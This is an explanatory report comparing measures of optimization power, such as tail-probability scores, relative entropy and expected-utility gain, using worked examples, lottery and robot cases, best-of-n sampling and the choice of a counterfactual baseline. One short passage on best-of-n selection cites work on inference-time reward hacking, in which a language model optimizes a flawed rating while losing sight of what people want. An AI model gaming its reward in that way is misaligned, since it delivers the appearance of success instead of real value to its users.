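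Even an entropy doesn't always increase by the full bit. Suppose a fair coin chooses between two programs. One ends in X4 or X5 with equal chance, and the other ends in X5 or X6 with equal chance. Each program has an entropy of 1 bit, but the mixture has 1.5 bits instead of 2, because X5 could have come from either program. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives the exact increase as the average relative entropy of the programs' distributions from the mixture. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) notes that this is also the mutual information between the coin and the final state, which is half a bit here.

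### Why average optimization power doesn't need it

Entropy is the average surprise of the individual results. In the flip between X4 and X7, each result has 1 bit of surprise under the process's own probabilities, so the average is 1 bit. Adding another bit for not knowing which result will occur would wrongly give 2 bits, because the average already includes that uncertainty. Average optimization power has the same structure, since each score in it is also a surprise.

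Optimization power and entropy use different distributions to measure surprise. Entropy uses the process's own probabilities, which change when two processes are mixed. The surprise of X7 is 0 bits if the process always reaches it, but 1 bit if the process reaches it half the time. This change produces the extra bit in the chain rule.

Optimization power measures surprise with the reference distribution p, which stays the same when the process tosses a coin. X7 has a reference probability of 1/8 whether the process reaches it always or half the time, so it scores 3 bits in both cases. The weights in the average already account for uncertainty about which state will occur, so adding a bit for the coin toss would count that uncertainty twice.

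One commenter on Armstrong's post gave nearly this explanation. The commenter argued that the rule for combining entropies applies only to probabilities, and that optimization power has nothing to do with ignorance until someone introduces uncertain outcomes. The reply was that optimization power is therefore not an entropy.

Armstrong compared the two because scores for independent tasks add, as entropies do. But surprises add too, so additivity doesn't imply the chain rule. *Entropy and Diversity* proves that entropy is essentially the only quantity that obeys the chain rule.

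Adding scores does cause double counting when tasks are linked. Suppose two switches are wired together so that, without the process, both would be in the good setting half the time and both in the bad setting otherwise. A process that puts both in the good setting scores 1 bit for each switch, but only 1 bit for the pair. Gietelink Oldenziel, in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, proposed a form of mutual information for such cases, which compares the tail probability of the joint result with the product of the separate tail probabilities. When both switches are in the good setting, the joint probability is 1/2 and the product is 1/4. The base-2 logarithm of their ratio is 1 bit, which is the amount the sum counts twice.

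In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also called his score a "negentropy", which means a shortfall of entropy. If the score were literally a negentropy, uncertainty would lower it instead of raising it. In the eight-state case, learning only that the result is X4 or better reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2. The shortfall is 1 bit, which matches X4's score. Learning that the result is X7 reduces the entropy to zero, and the shortfall of 3 bits matches X7's score. An equal mixture of these two distributions gives X7 a probability of 5/8 and X4, X5 and X6 a probability of 1/8 each. Its entropy is 1.55 bits, so its shortfall is 1.45 bits, less than the 2-bit average of the two separate shortfalls.

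### Steering the result and looking at it

When the score is a relative entropy, looking at the result adds a bit. The flip between X4 and X7 has a relative entropy of 2 bits from p. Once an observer sees which state occurred, all the probability is on that state and the relative entropy is 3 bits, which includes the 1 bit the observer learned by looking.

The general rule is the compensation identity, which *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) states for any mixture q of distributions qᵢ with weights wᵢ:

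Σ wᵢ D(qᵢ‖p) = D(q‖p) + Σ wᵢ D(qᵢ‖q)

If looking reveals the branch, the left side is the average score after looking. The first term on the right is the score before looking, and the last term is the information gained. This last term equals the entropy of the weights when the branches share no states, a fact that *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) uses in a proof. For the flip, seeing the result doubles the probability of the state that occurred, from one half to one, so the gain is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

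If each branch is a single final state, the left side is the cross-entropy of q with p. Relative entropy subtracts the entropy of q from this cross-entropy, so the entropy of q is the information someone could still gain by looking at the final state.

A hint about the result raises the score by less than seeing the result does. The earlier hint, which leaves the observer either 75% or 25% confident of X7, provides 0.19 bits of information about the state, so it raises the relative entropy of the flip from 2 bits to 2.19.

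In Yudkowsky's example, a switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Someone who doesn't know the switch's position can remove 1 bit of uncertainty by forcing it to the good setting or by looking at it, but only forcing it steers the outcome. If q gives the probability of each outcome given the person's action, before anyone sees the result, then forcing the switch has a relative entropy of 1 bit and looking has zero. If the person instead updates q after looking, looking also scores 1 bit, even when the switch is in the bad setting.

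So relative entropy measures steering only if q leaves out what the observer learned by looking at the result. Otherwise, someone who only watches the eight-state case would always score 3 bits. Average optimization power doesn't need this restriction, because looking at the result doesn't change it on average, but someone who only looks at the switch still has an expected score of half a bit.

### A switch with different levels of reliability

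Suppose the switch would be in the good setting half the time without the process, and the process can raise this chance. The next table compares the scores at four levels of reliability. The figures are this report's own calculations from the definitions. The last row is in standard deviations and the others are in bits.

| Chance of the good setting | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
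| Average optimization power | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average plus the entropy of q | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Relative entropy of q from p | 0 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Average with p minus average with q | 0 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 0 | 0.21 | 0.74 | Infinite |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Adding the entropy of q gives perfect control the lowest score in its row. The score peaks at 1.58 bits when the chance of the good setting is two thirds, then falls as the process becomes more reliable. Even a process that lowers the chance to 25% scores 1.06 bits, slightly more than a process that always saves the world.

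Average optimization power rises linearly with reliability, so an improvement from 50% to 75% adds as much as one from 75% to 100%. With relative entropy, the same two improvements add 0.19 and 0.81 bits. An observer who looks at the switch always ends with a relative entropy of 1 bit, because each setting had a reference probability of one half. At 75% reliability, 0.19 bits of this come from steering and 0.81 from looking. At 90%, 0.53 bits come from steering and 0.47 from looking.

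This uneven credit makes sense for measuring how much information control requires. In Touchette and Lloyd's single-bit example, a controller whose sensor is wrong 10% of the time has 0.53 bits of information and makes the result 90% reliable. But uneven credit makes less sense for measuring success, because each extra percentage point of reliability is worth the same to anyone who wants the world saved.

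Gietelink Oldenziel's difference between two averages, in the fourth row, can penalize the same uncertainty twice. At 90% reliability, the average with p as the reference falls from 1 bit to 0.9 because failures score zero. The formula then subtracts another 0.14 bits because the same 10% chance of failure makes the result unpredictable.

Subtracting p's own average score of half a bit is a simpler way to give zero to a process that changes nothing. The scores would then be 0, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, exactly half the gains in standard deviations. This method would count the risk of failure only once, but with more than two states it would still have plain averaging's problems with ranking gambles.

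### Chance in the process and ignorance in the observer

Chance and ignorance can produce the same q, but only chance limits what a process can reliably achieve. Suppose a machine for setting the switch is equally likely to be one of two models. The reliable model always chooses the good setting, and the random model tosses a fair coin. The observer doesn't know which model it is, so q gives the good setting a probability of 75%, and the relative entropy is 0.19 bits. But the relative entropy is 1 bit for the reliable model and zero for the random one, so the average is 0.5 bits. The difference of 0.31 bits is the information that the model provides about the result.

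If the machine then chooses the good setting ten times in a row, the observer can be 99.9% sure that it is the reliable model. The relative entropy the observer calculates for the next run rises from 0.19 to 0.99 bits, although the machine hasn't changed.

An owner's ignorance about a machine should make the machine's score less certain, not lower. With relative entropy, we can achieve this by scoring each model separately and then averaging the scores, which gives 0.5 bits instead of 0.19. The random model's coin still lowers the result, as it should if the aim is to measure control. Average optimization power is 0.75 bits either way, because the reliable model scores 1 bit and the random model 0.5.

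Scoring the models separately requires a clear line between chance and ignorance, and we can't always draw one. Someone who could predict every coin toss might divide the random model's runs into those in which it is certain to choose the good setting and those in which it is certain to choose the bad one. Each group would have a relative entropy of 1 bit, so a machine with no control over the result would appear to have complete control. If the world is deterministic, the runs can in principle always be divided this way. Average optimization power avoids the problem because the random model still averages half a bit after the division.

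Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether an observer's knowledge should affect the score. One objected that knowing more about how a system works would make its results look less optimized, until nothing counted as an optimizer to someone who knew everything. The reply was that the score is calculated as if no optimizer were present, which the observer doesn't have to believe.

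Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the chance of a tidy room would be 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. The participant argued that these bits measure a difference between the actual world and a counterfactual one, not a reduction in uncertainty. A critic saw no distinction between these two kinds of measurement, because learning that the answer to a question is yes also rules out the possibility that it was no.

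The two differ for an owner who is certain that the robot will succeed. Seeing the tidy room doesn't reduce the owner's uncertainty, but the robot still scores 11 bits. The two match only when the observer's beliefs before looking are the same as p.

Learning more about the result also doesn't push the score toward zero if p stays fixed. The participant who gave the robot example noted that new information can move the actual world closer to the counterfactual one or further from it. In expectation, new information leaves average optimization power unchanged and, by the compensation identity, can't lower relative entropy. The objection has more force if the new information also changes p.

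The critic compared the problem to one in thermodynamics. If entropy only describes what people know, it seems to follow that ice cubes melt because people become less certain about their state. One commenter responded by proposing Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a complete description of something. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about it. The commenter suggested that a system is being objectively optimized when its complexity falls, but was still working on the mathematics.

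This would remove the observer's beliefs from the definition, but it would also remove the preferences. Few readers would prefer a book of blank pages to a play, even though the blank book is less complex. An observer who doesn't know which state has occurred would still need a way to combine the complexities of the possible states.

The choice between average optimization power and relative entropy matters less when the scores are high. If the robot's owner hasn't looked and is only 90% sure that the room is tidy, the average is 9.9 bits and the relative entropy is 9.43. The 0.47-bit gap is the entropy of the owner's uncertainty, which is at most 1 bit when there are two possible states. For the switch, where perfect control scores only 1 bit, a gap of 0.47 bits is almost half the possible score.

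## Whether chance results earn credit

Average optimization power gives some credit to chance. A process that changes nothing averages 1.09 bits in the eight-state case, 0.5 bits with two equally likely states, and 1.40 bits with 100.

When the reference distribution is continuous, so that no single state or tie has a positive probability, the do-nothing score is always 1.44 bits. The reason is that one result in ten falls in the best tenth of the distribution, one in a hundred in the best hundredth, and so on. The tail probability is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A score above s bits needs a tail probability below 2⁻ˢ, which has a probability of 2⁻ˢ. Adding up these probabilities over all values of s gives the average:

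∫₀^∞ 2⁻ˢ ds = 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits

If some individual states have positive probability, high scores are no more common than this, so the do-nothing score is at most 1.44 bits.

The credit builds up when an observer adds scores across tasks. A process that does nothing in ten independent tasks totals 14.4 bits on average. A single score of 14.4 bits would mean that a result at least as good occurs by chance about once in 22,000 tries, but a ten-task total at least that high occurs by chance 46% of the time. If the observer instead ranks the ten results together, for example by total utility, and scores the combined result once, the do-nothing process again averages at most 1.44 bits.

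Subtracting the do-nothing score can't separate luck from control in a single run. A process that reaches X7 gets 3 − 1.09 = 1.91 bits whether it always reaches X7 or did so this time by chance.

### The lottery winner

A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post objected to scoring a process by the result it achieved. Someone who wins the lottery has still made a bad bet, so the win doesn't show that they were rational. The commenter suggested scoring a process by either its worst or its expected result across a range of starting states.

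Armstrong replied that the passage covered only outcomes that are certain. Anyone offered a choice between winning the lottery and not winning would choose to win. When the outcome is uncertain, he said, we should score the decision to buy a ticket, which usually has a negative expected value.

Suppose a $2 lottery ticket pays $1 million with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, the chance of getting 20 heads in a row. Buying it loses $1.05 on average. Suppose also that, without any optimization, a person would toss a coin to decide whether to buy it.

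| What the observer scores | Optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|
| The win | 21 |
| Buying a ticket | 0.00002 |
| Tossing a coin to decide | 0.50 |
| Not buying | 1.00 |

Averaging correctly scores buying a ticket below leaving the decision to the coin, but only because the prize is small. If the prize rises to $10 million, the ticket gains $7.54 on average, but its score stays almost zero because the order of the results hasn't changed. Scoring by the worst result has the same fault, since a losing ticket scores zero whatever the prize.

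Armstrong's reply works for an observer who knows the lottery's odds. It helps less if the observer knows only that a person is rich and has to work out how much of that wealth came from luck.

### The best of several random draws

Earlier we interpreted scores by imagining a search that keeps the best of several random draws. If the search makes n draws from the reference distribution, we can use the same model to see how much credit chance results earn under each measure.

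Assume a continuous reference. The score of a single draw then behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that doesn't age, with an average of 1.44 bits. The score of the best draw is like the lifetime of the last of n bulbs to fail. While k bulbs are still burning, the average wait for the next failure is 1/k of a single bulb's average lifetime. Adding the waits gives:

Average optimization power = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2 bits

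The sum in brackets is the nth harmonic number. For n = 4 it is 25/12, so the average is 3.01 bits. A single draw with no selection already averages 1.44 bits, so selection adds 1.56.

For relative entropy, we need to know how much more common each result becomes. The best of n draws has a tail probability above t only if all n draws do, which has a probability of (1 − t)ⁿ. It follows that a result with tail probability t is n(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it would be with one draw. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of this ratio. The factor n contributes log n. For the best draw, 1 − t is the largest of n uniform random numbers, and its natural logarithm averages −1/n. In natural logarithms, then:

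D = log n − (n − 1)/n

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. For n = 4, the relative entropy is 0.92 bits.

| Number of draws | Average optimization power (bits) | Average less the do-nothing score | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 3.43 | 2.65 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 9.39 | 8.56 |

Once n is large, doubling it adds about 1 bit to every column, so the measures differ by nearly constant amounts. Gietelink Oldenziel's order-based relative entropy matches the third column because the average it subtracts is always 1.44 bits for a continuous distribution.

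The measures disagree much more if the process keeps the worst of four draws instead of the best. Relative entropy is still 0.92 bits, but average optimization power falls to 0.36 bits, which is 1.08 bits below the do-nothing score. Subtracting the do-nothing score therefore shows that the process did harm, while relative entropy shows only that it had an effect.

Searches can also build on one another. If one process keeps the better of two draws, and a second keeps the better of two results from the first, the outcome is the same as the best of four draws. The logarithm of the number of draws gives 1 bit for each step and 2 bits for the whole search, so the scores add up. Under relative entropy, each step scores 0.28 bits but the whole search scores 0.92, more than the sum of its steps. The commenter on Armstrong's post who proposed estimating the number of draws warned that stacked optimizers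 may not behave like one larger search, and they won't if they rank the options differently.

An observer who sees only the result can't estimate n, the number of draws, very precisely. If the result is in the top 1/1,024 of the reference distribution, the best estimate is about 1,024 draws. But any number from about 50 to 4,700 would make that result at least one eighth as likely as 1,024 draws would.

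### Selection in language models

People who work with language models call this procedure best-of-n sampling. The model generates n answers to a prompt, a separate program called a reward model rates them, and the system returns the highest-rated one. Researchers want higher ratings without moving the model too far from its original behaviour, and they usually measure that distance by relative entropy.

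In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper limit on the relative entropy. Many papers had treated it as the exact value. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer is better. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, so the true relative entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.56 bits for 1,024 draws.

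The formula fails here because the same answer keeps coming up, so further draws add little. It is nearly exact when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues showed that, for n draws, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats if no answer has a probability above δ. With 100 draws and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is less than 0.03 bits.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derived the formula from the largest of n exponential variables, the same quantity as the lifetime of the last light bulb to burn out. The formula is exact if every answer has a different reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. With a finite list of answers, it is an upper bound. In the eight-state case, the best of four draws reaches X7 41% of the time and has a relative entropy of 0.90 bits,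 slightly below the formula's 0.92.

Mroueh also connected relative entropy to the gain in expected reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected reward can rise by at most √(2D) standard deviations, where D is the relative entropy in natural units. For the best of four, the limit is 1.13 standard deviations and the actual gain is 1.03.

More recent work mostly keeps relative entropy as the measure of selection:

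- Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, compared best-of-n with training that maximizes expected reward within a fixed budget of relative entropy. They proved that the difference between the two, per unit of output, vanishes for long outputs if the number of draws grows exponentially with length. Their proof covers outputs in which each part depends on what came before.
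- *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a limit for a softer form of selection, which favours highly rated answers without always choosing the top one.
- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the relative entropy when the number of draws is itself random.
- *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) departs from relative entropy. It uses a measure tied to the number of draws that any method would need to imitate the target distribution within a given tolerance.

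Uncertainty about the number of draws also lowers relative entropy. If the number varies from run to run but averages four, the formula in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives 0.71 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for exactly four draws. An observer who learns the number used in each run and calculates relative entropy from it gets 0.86 bits on average. Average optimization power is 2.89 bits whether or not the observer knows the number.

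None of these distances depends on whether the ratings are good. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argued that distance alone can't show which methods are most vulnerable to a flawed rating, because a small change can concentrate probability on an error that was already fairly likely. If the ratings are unrelated to what people want, choosing the best-rated of four answers still has a relative entropy of 0.92 bits. Its average optimization power, measured by people's real preferences, is 1.44 bits, which is exactly the score for doing nothing.

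### A high score as evidence of an optimizer

Bayesian updating needs the ratio of the actual result's probabilities with and without an optimizer. This was the point of the 2008 objection about p-values, and it conflicts with Yudkowsky's claim in *Measuring Optimization Power* that the score, which is based on the tail probability, "plugs directly into Bayesian updating".

Suppose the only possible optimizer reaches X4 or X7 with equal chance. Each result has a probability of 1/2 with the optimizer and 1/8 without it, so each favours the optimizer by 4 to 1. The two results are equally good evidence for the optimizer, even though X4 has an optimization power of 1 bit and X7 has 3 bits.

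When the optimizer is present, the average logarithm of this ratio is the relative entropy. One run of a process that keeps the best of four draws therefore provides 0.92 bits of evidence on average. No single result can favour that process over chance by more than 4 to 1, even a result that scores 10 bits. A lottery win provides no evidence of skill if skilled and unskilled players have the same chance of winning.

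The commenter who raised the objection added that Yudkowsky's claim might work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. This assumption makes the odds double with each extra bit, but it also needs an upper limit on the number of bits. If an optimizer's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 bits, a 10-bit result favours an optimizer over chance by about 15 to 1. If the range extends to 1,000 bits, the odds are only about 1.5 to 1. The commenter seems right that anyone who relies on this assumption should state it.

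### How much evidence a tail probability can provide

An observer may have no particular optimizer in mind, much as a statistician may test a hypothesis without a definite alternative. In 2001, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger worked out how strongly a p-value can count against chance for a broad family of alternatives (*Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*).

In their family, the tail probability t has density ξtᶿ, where θ = ξ − 1 and ξ is between 0 and 1. Setting ξ to 1 gives pure chance, and lower values make small tail probabilities more common. In terms of optimization power, the scores have the same exponential shape as chance scores but a higher average. The value of ξ that makes the observed t most likely is 1/ln(1/t), which limits the odds against chance to:

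1 / (e × t × ln(1/t)), for t below 1/e

For a 10-bit result, t is 1/1,024 and the limit is about 54 to 1, which is only 5.8 bits of evidence. The optimizer's scores must average exactly 10 bits to reach this limit, so the figure already assumes the most favourable member of the family. If only one process in a thousand contains an optimizer, evidence of 54 to 1 raises the probability that this one does to just 5%.

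Weaker results provide much less. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 4.3 bits of optimization power and supports odds of at most 2.5 to 1. Sellke and colleagues considered a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among trials with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% involve such a drug, and usually near 50% do. Among all trials with a p-value below 0.05, the minimum drops to about 5%. Treating a result as "this good or better" therefore makes it look like stronger evidence than it is, as the 2008 commenter complained.

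The limit of 54 to 1 depends on the family of alternatives, which does not include best-of-n selection. A process that keeps the best of 1,024 draws makes a result with a tail probability of 1/1,024 about 377 times as likely as chance does. Its scores cluster around 10 bits, whereas the scores in the family are widely spread. The limit holds more generally when the logarithm of one over the p-value has a decreasing hazard rate under the alternative (Sellke, 2017, *On the Interpretation of P-Values*). This means that the higher the level a score is known to have reached, the less likely the score is to lie within the next fraction of a bit above that level. For the best of several draws, the hazard rate increases.

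If the alternatives are unrestricted, a continuous reference allows odds of any size, because someone can always imagine an optimizer that aims for almost exactly the observed result. Sellke and colleagues recommended their limit mainly for cases with no explicit alternative, and preferred a direct comparison when there is one. Likewise, an observer measuring optimization power who can say what an optimizer would probably achieve should use those probabilities instead of the tail.

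All of these calculations also require the preference ordering to be fixed before the observer sees the result. Yudkowsky raised this problem using 30 coin tosses, where any sequence scores 30 bits if the observer decides afterwards that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answered that part of the evidence has to go towards inferring the preferences. If the observer picks the most flattering of 1,024 possible orderings after seeing the result, chance can produce a 30-bit score as often as once in 2²⁰ tries instead of once in 2³⁰. The choice of ordering can therefore use up 10 of the 30 bits.

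## Which unoptimized world the score is measured against

Scoring a result also requires choosing the reference distribution p first. The examples so far have stated p, but in practice someone has to decide what the world would be like without the process, and then compare worlds with the process to worlds without it.

### Matching worlds with and without the process

Armstrong noticed in 2012 that a complete final state includes whether the process exists, which is a problem even in the eight-state case. When we say that X0 to X7 are equally likely under p, we mean eight worlds without the process. A process that reaches X6 reaches a version of X6 that contains the process, and p gives that version a probability of zero. To treat the two versions as one state, we have to ignore some detail, which Armstrong called coarse-graining. He was uneasy about this step, which also pairs the ordinary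 X0 with an X0 that contains the process, a world the process would never allow.

How much this matters depends on the measure. The table assumes utilities from 0 to 7 and a process that is certain to reach the state shown. In the last row, the process adds 0.01 to the utility of any world in which it exists.

| Treatment of the two versions | Optimization power of X6 (bits) | Optimization power of X7 (bits) | Relative entropy for X7 (bits) | Gain in expected utility for X7 |
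|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Separate but equally good | 2 | 3 | Infinite | 3.5 |
| Separate, and slightly better with the process | 3 | Infinite | Infinite | 3.51 |

Optimization power stays finite in the second row because the preference ordering ranks X7 with the process and X7 without it as equally good. But if the process prefers existing even slightly, no world without it is as good as the X7 it reaches, and the score becomes infinite. Relative entropy fails as soon as the two versions are treated as separate states, while the gain in expected utility barely changes.

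Armstrong had already met the problem with relative entropy in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post about designing AI systems that change the world as little as possible. One of his suggestions was to choose a huge number of measurements, such as the GDP of every country and the volume of sewage pumped through every city, and group worlds whose measurements nearly agree. He admitted that this could group worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds they would consider the same. The choice of groups also affects the score. Matching each X with its twin gives a guaranteed X7 a relative entropy of 3 bits, but measurements too crude to tell X4, X5, X6 and X7 apart would give it only 1 bit.

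A commenter on that post objected that tiny physical effects grow. The electrical activity of a computer could eventually determine whether a hurricane forms, so hardly any detail would stay the same. The reply was that an observer who can't predict hurricanes gives them about the same probability with or without the computer. This is a good answer if we compare probabilities rather than individual worlds. Armstrong's post makes the same distinction by estimating each distribution first and then taking the difference.

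### What "absent" means

In 2012, Altair couldn't work out how to specify the possible worlds "in the absence of" an optimization process. The matter that makes up the process could have disappeared, or it could still be there but not acting, in which case we would need to define what counts as doing nothing.

For some AI systems, the unoptimized world is clearly defined. In Armstrong's post on reduced impact, one AI writes the code for a second AI and sends it down a wire, where a chance event occasionally erases it. "Absent" then means that the code was erased, and p is the distribution of final states in that case.

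Natural selection and forest fires have no wire to disconnect, so it is less clear what the world without them would be. Altair counted a forest fire as an optimization process because it reliably turns forests into burnt ones. Suppose lightning starts a fire and the forest burns down. If "without the fire" means without that lightning strike, there might be a 1 in 4 chance that another fire would have burned the forest the same summer, so the score is 2 bits. If it means that wood can't burn, the forest could not have burned down, so the score is infinite.

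The score also depends on timing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) compares three baselines for judging how much an AI has changed the world: the state in which it started, the world in which it never acted, and the world in which it stops acting from now on. The paper is about limiting an AI's effects, but the baselines also give different optimization scores. If the room-tidying robot from earlier did its work yesterday and has been idle since, it still scores 11 bits today against a world in which it never acted, but almost nothing against one in which it stops acting this morning. The starting state is the worst baseline for measuring optimization, because the robot would get credit for any improvement since then, even one it didn't cause, such as better weather.

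### Counting the possibilities

A uniform count avoids these questions by giving every possible result the same weight, but the score then depends on which results are counted as possible.

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky's measure, made this objection, and Armstrong illustrated it with a printer. An agent has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the score is log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits. With twenty digits, the score rises to about 66 bits because there are more worse numbers the agent could have printed, even though the task is no harder.

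A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of compressing the human genome, where it probably makes no difference whether the search covers programs of up to 1 gigabyte or up to 10. With a uniform count, though, the higher limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the shortest program that works.

A uniform count fails if there is no limit. The score for printing 0 grows without bound as the limit rises. If the agent instead prefers larger numbers, printing a million scores zero, because almost all whole numbers are larger.

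Giving simpler results more weight makes the score depend less on the digit limit. If one-digit numbers get half the total weight, two-digit numbers a quarter, and so on, printing 0 scores about 4.3 bits whether the limit is ten digits or twenty. But the task doesn't determine how quickly the weight should fall. If each extra digit cuts it to a tenth instead of a half, the score is 3.5 bits.

Relative entropy has the same problem as optimization power here, with the same 33 and 66 bits. The gain in expected utility avoids this problem, at least for the printer. If the utility of printing N is −N, the gain is about 1.73 standard deviations with either limit, because raising the limit increases the gain and the standard deviation by the same factor.

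This depends on how the added results are spread. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined ranking the laws of physics holding as the best outcome, followed by a "zillion" ways of breaking them. If every outcome counts equally, anything would look like a superb optimizer. With a million equally bad ways of breaking the laws, an ordinary day scores 19.9 bits, and its gain is 1,000 standard deviations. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* warned of a related problem. If we choose whichever goal gives a system the highest score, we will tend to conclude that everyone wants the laws of physics to hold and succeeds perfectly.

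The commenter with the list concluded that p has to come from a counterfactual, such as what would happen with no optimizer or with something else in its place. A uniform count is then reasonable only when the results would be equally likely.

### Random outputs and doing nothing

A commenter replying to Altair proposed keeping the process in place but replacing its output with random noise. For an AI that affects the world only through a 1-gigabit network connection, p would come from giving equal weight to each of the 2^(10⁹) signals it could send in a second. The commenter liked this because it separates optimization from physical power. People paralysed by nerve damage don't lose any optimization power, since "raise an arm" is missing from their random outputs as well as their real ones.

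Altair had already considered random outputs and thought they were the wrong baseline. A forest fire or a car factory has no clear list of outputs, and weighting all outputs equally needs a justification. Random outputs can also be destructive. A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, whereas a car with no capability just sits there. The commenter replied that a powerful machine with zero intelligence would behave exactly like the car with random controls. For natural selection, the commenter suggested comparing a real population with hypothetical ones that had kept a random subset of the mutations that occurred.

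That suggestion is useful for natural selection, but the printer problem arises again for the AI. If only one signal achieves the AI's goal, the AI scores a billion bits for one second of work, and two billion if someone doubles the connection speed.

Doing nothing isn't always a more neutral reference than noise. Naiff and Goel describe a self-driving car that will crash if it does nothing as it approaches a bend. The next table gives invented probabilities of avoiding a crash under several references, and the score against each reference for a car that is certain to avoid one.

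| Reference | Chance of no crash | Optimization power (bits) | Gain in standard deviations | Gain as a share of the utility range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops steering at the bend | 1/1,024 | 10 | 32 | 0.999 |
| Random steering | 1/128 | 7 | 11.3 | 0.992 |
| Uniform count of the two results | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nobody ever switched the car on | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| A person drives instead | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

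The car is certain to reach the only good state, so relative entropy equals optimization power in every row. All the scores shown therefore depend heavily on the reference, although the last column can't exceed 1. The share of the largest available gain would be 1 in every row, but only because the car always achieves the best result.

The rows also have different uses. Someone deciding whether to replace a human driver with the software needs the last row, and someone testing whether the steering works needs the first.

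### The observer's beliefs

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel let p be an observer's beliefs about what will happen if nobody acts, or if someone takes a default action. This covers cases that have no natural count or list of outputs, but two observers can then give the same result different scores. One reason, which Yudkowsky mentioned in his eighth remark, is that people give high probability to solutions they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find them. If a person thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that someone would solve a puzzle without the machine, the machine scores 1 bit for solving it. Measured against random guesses that succeed one time in a million, it scores about 20 bits. Yudkowsky thought this tendency partly explained why people say that AI has made no progress.

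Garrett Baker raised the earlier objection that more knowledge makes a system look less optimized. He added that writing an optimization algorithm yourself would seem to stop it from being one, because you know where it will end up. MacDermott replied with the example of the room-tidying robot, whose score of 11 bits depends only on uncertainty about the room without the robot. If the owner lowers the chance that the room would have been tidy anyway from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits. If the owner instead learns that there was a 1 in 2 chance of a cleaner coming that day, the score falls to 1 bit.

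This answers the objection as Baker stated it, but complete knowledge is still a problem. Someone who knew everything would know whether the room would have been tidy anyway, so the score would be zero if it would have been tidy and infinite if not. MacDermott acknowledged that p must not contain zeros, which is a standard rule for Bayesian beliefs. Relative entropy would also be either zero or infinite. The gain in expected utility stays finite in fixed units but is undefined when measured in standard deviations.

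An observer who is partly uncertain about p can score a process in two ways. In an earlier example, a process was certain to reach X7, but nobody knew whether X7's reference probability was 1/8 or 1/2. If the two are equally plausible, the observer can average them into a single reference probability of 5/16, which gives 1.68 bits, or score the process against each and average the scores, which gives 2 bits. The first method never gives the higher score, because the negative logarithm is convex. Relative entropy gives the same two figures. The gain in expected utility is the same by either method if its unit doesn't depend on p.

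Combining the references makes sense when the observer wants to know how likely the result was without the process, given everything they know. Averaging the scores makes sense when one of the references is a real frequency that the observer could discover. But if a reference gives the result zero probability, even a tiny chance that this reference is correct makes the average score infinite.

### Learning about the counterfactual from an experiment

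Baker's side of the discussion also argued that the world goes only one way, so the baseline consists of counterfactuals, which exist only in someone's mind. One critic noted that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley, but asked how we know this, and argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem".

MacDermott was not convinced that this rules out counterfactuals, but offered a way to avoid imagining them. One could set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set it up the same way and record what happens without it.

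Experiments can provide evidence about p, but supporting a high score takes many trials. If the room stays untidy in 100 trials without the robot, the chance of a tidy room could still be as high as 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level), so the results support a score of only about 5 bits. Supporting 11 bits would take about 6,100 trials without a single tidy room. The experimenter also has to decide whether "without the robot" means an empty room, a robot that is switched off, or a person with a broom. Some baselines can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun the history of life without natural selection.

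### Removing the agent requires finding it first

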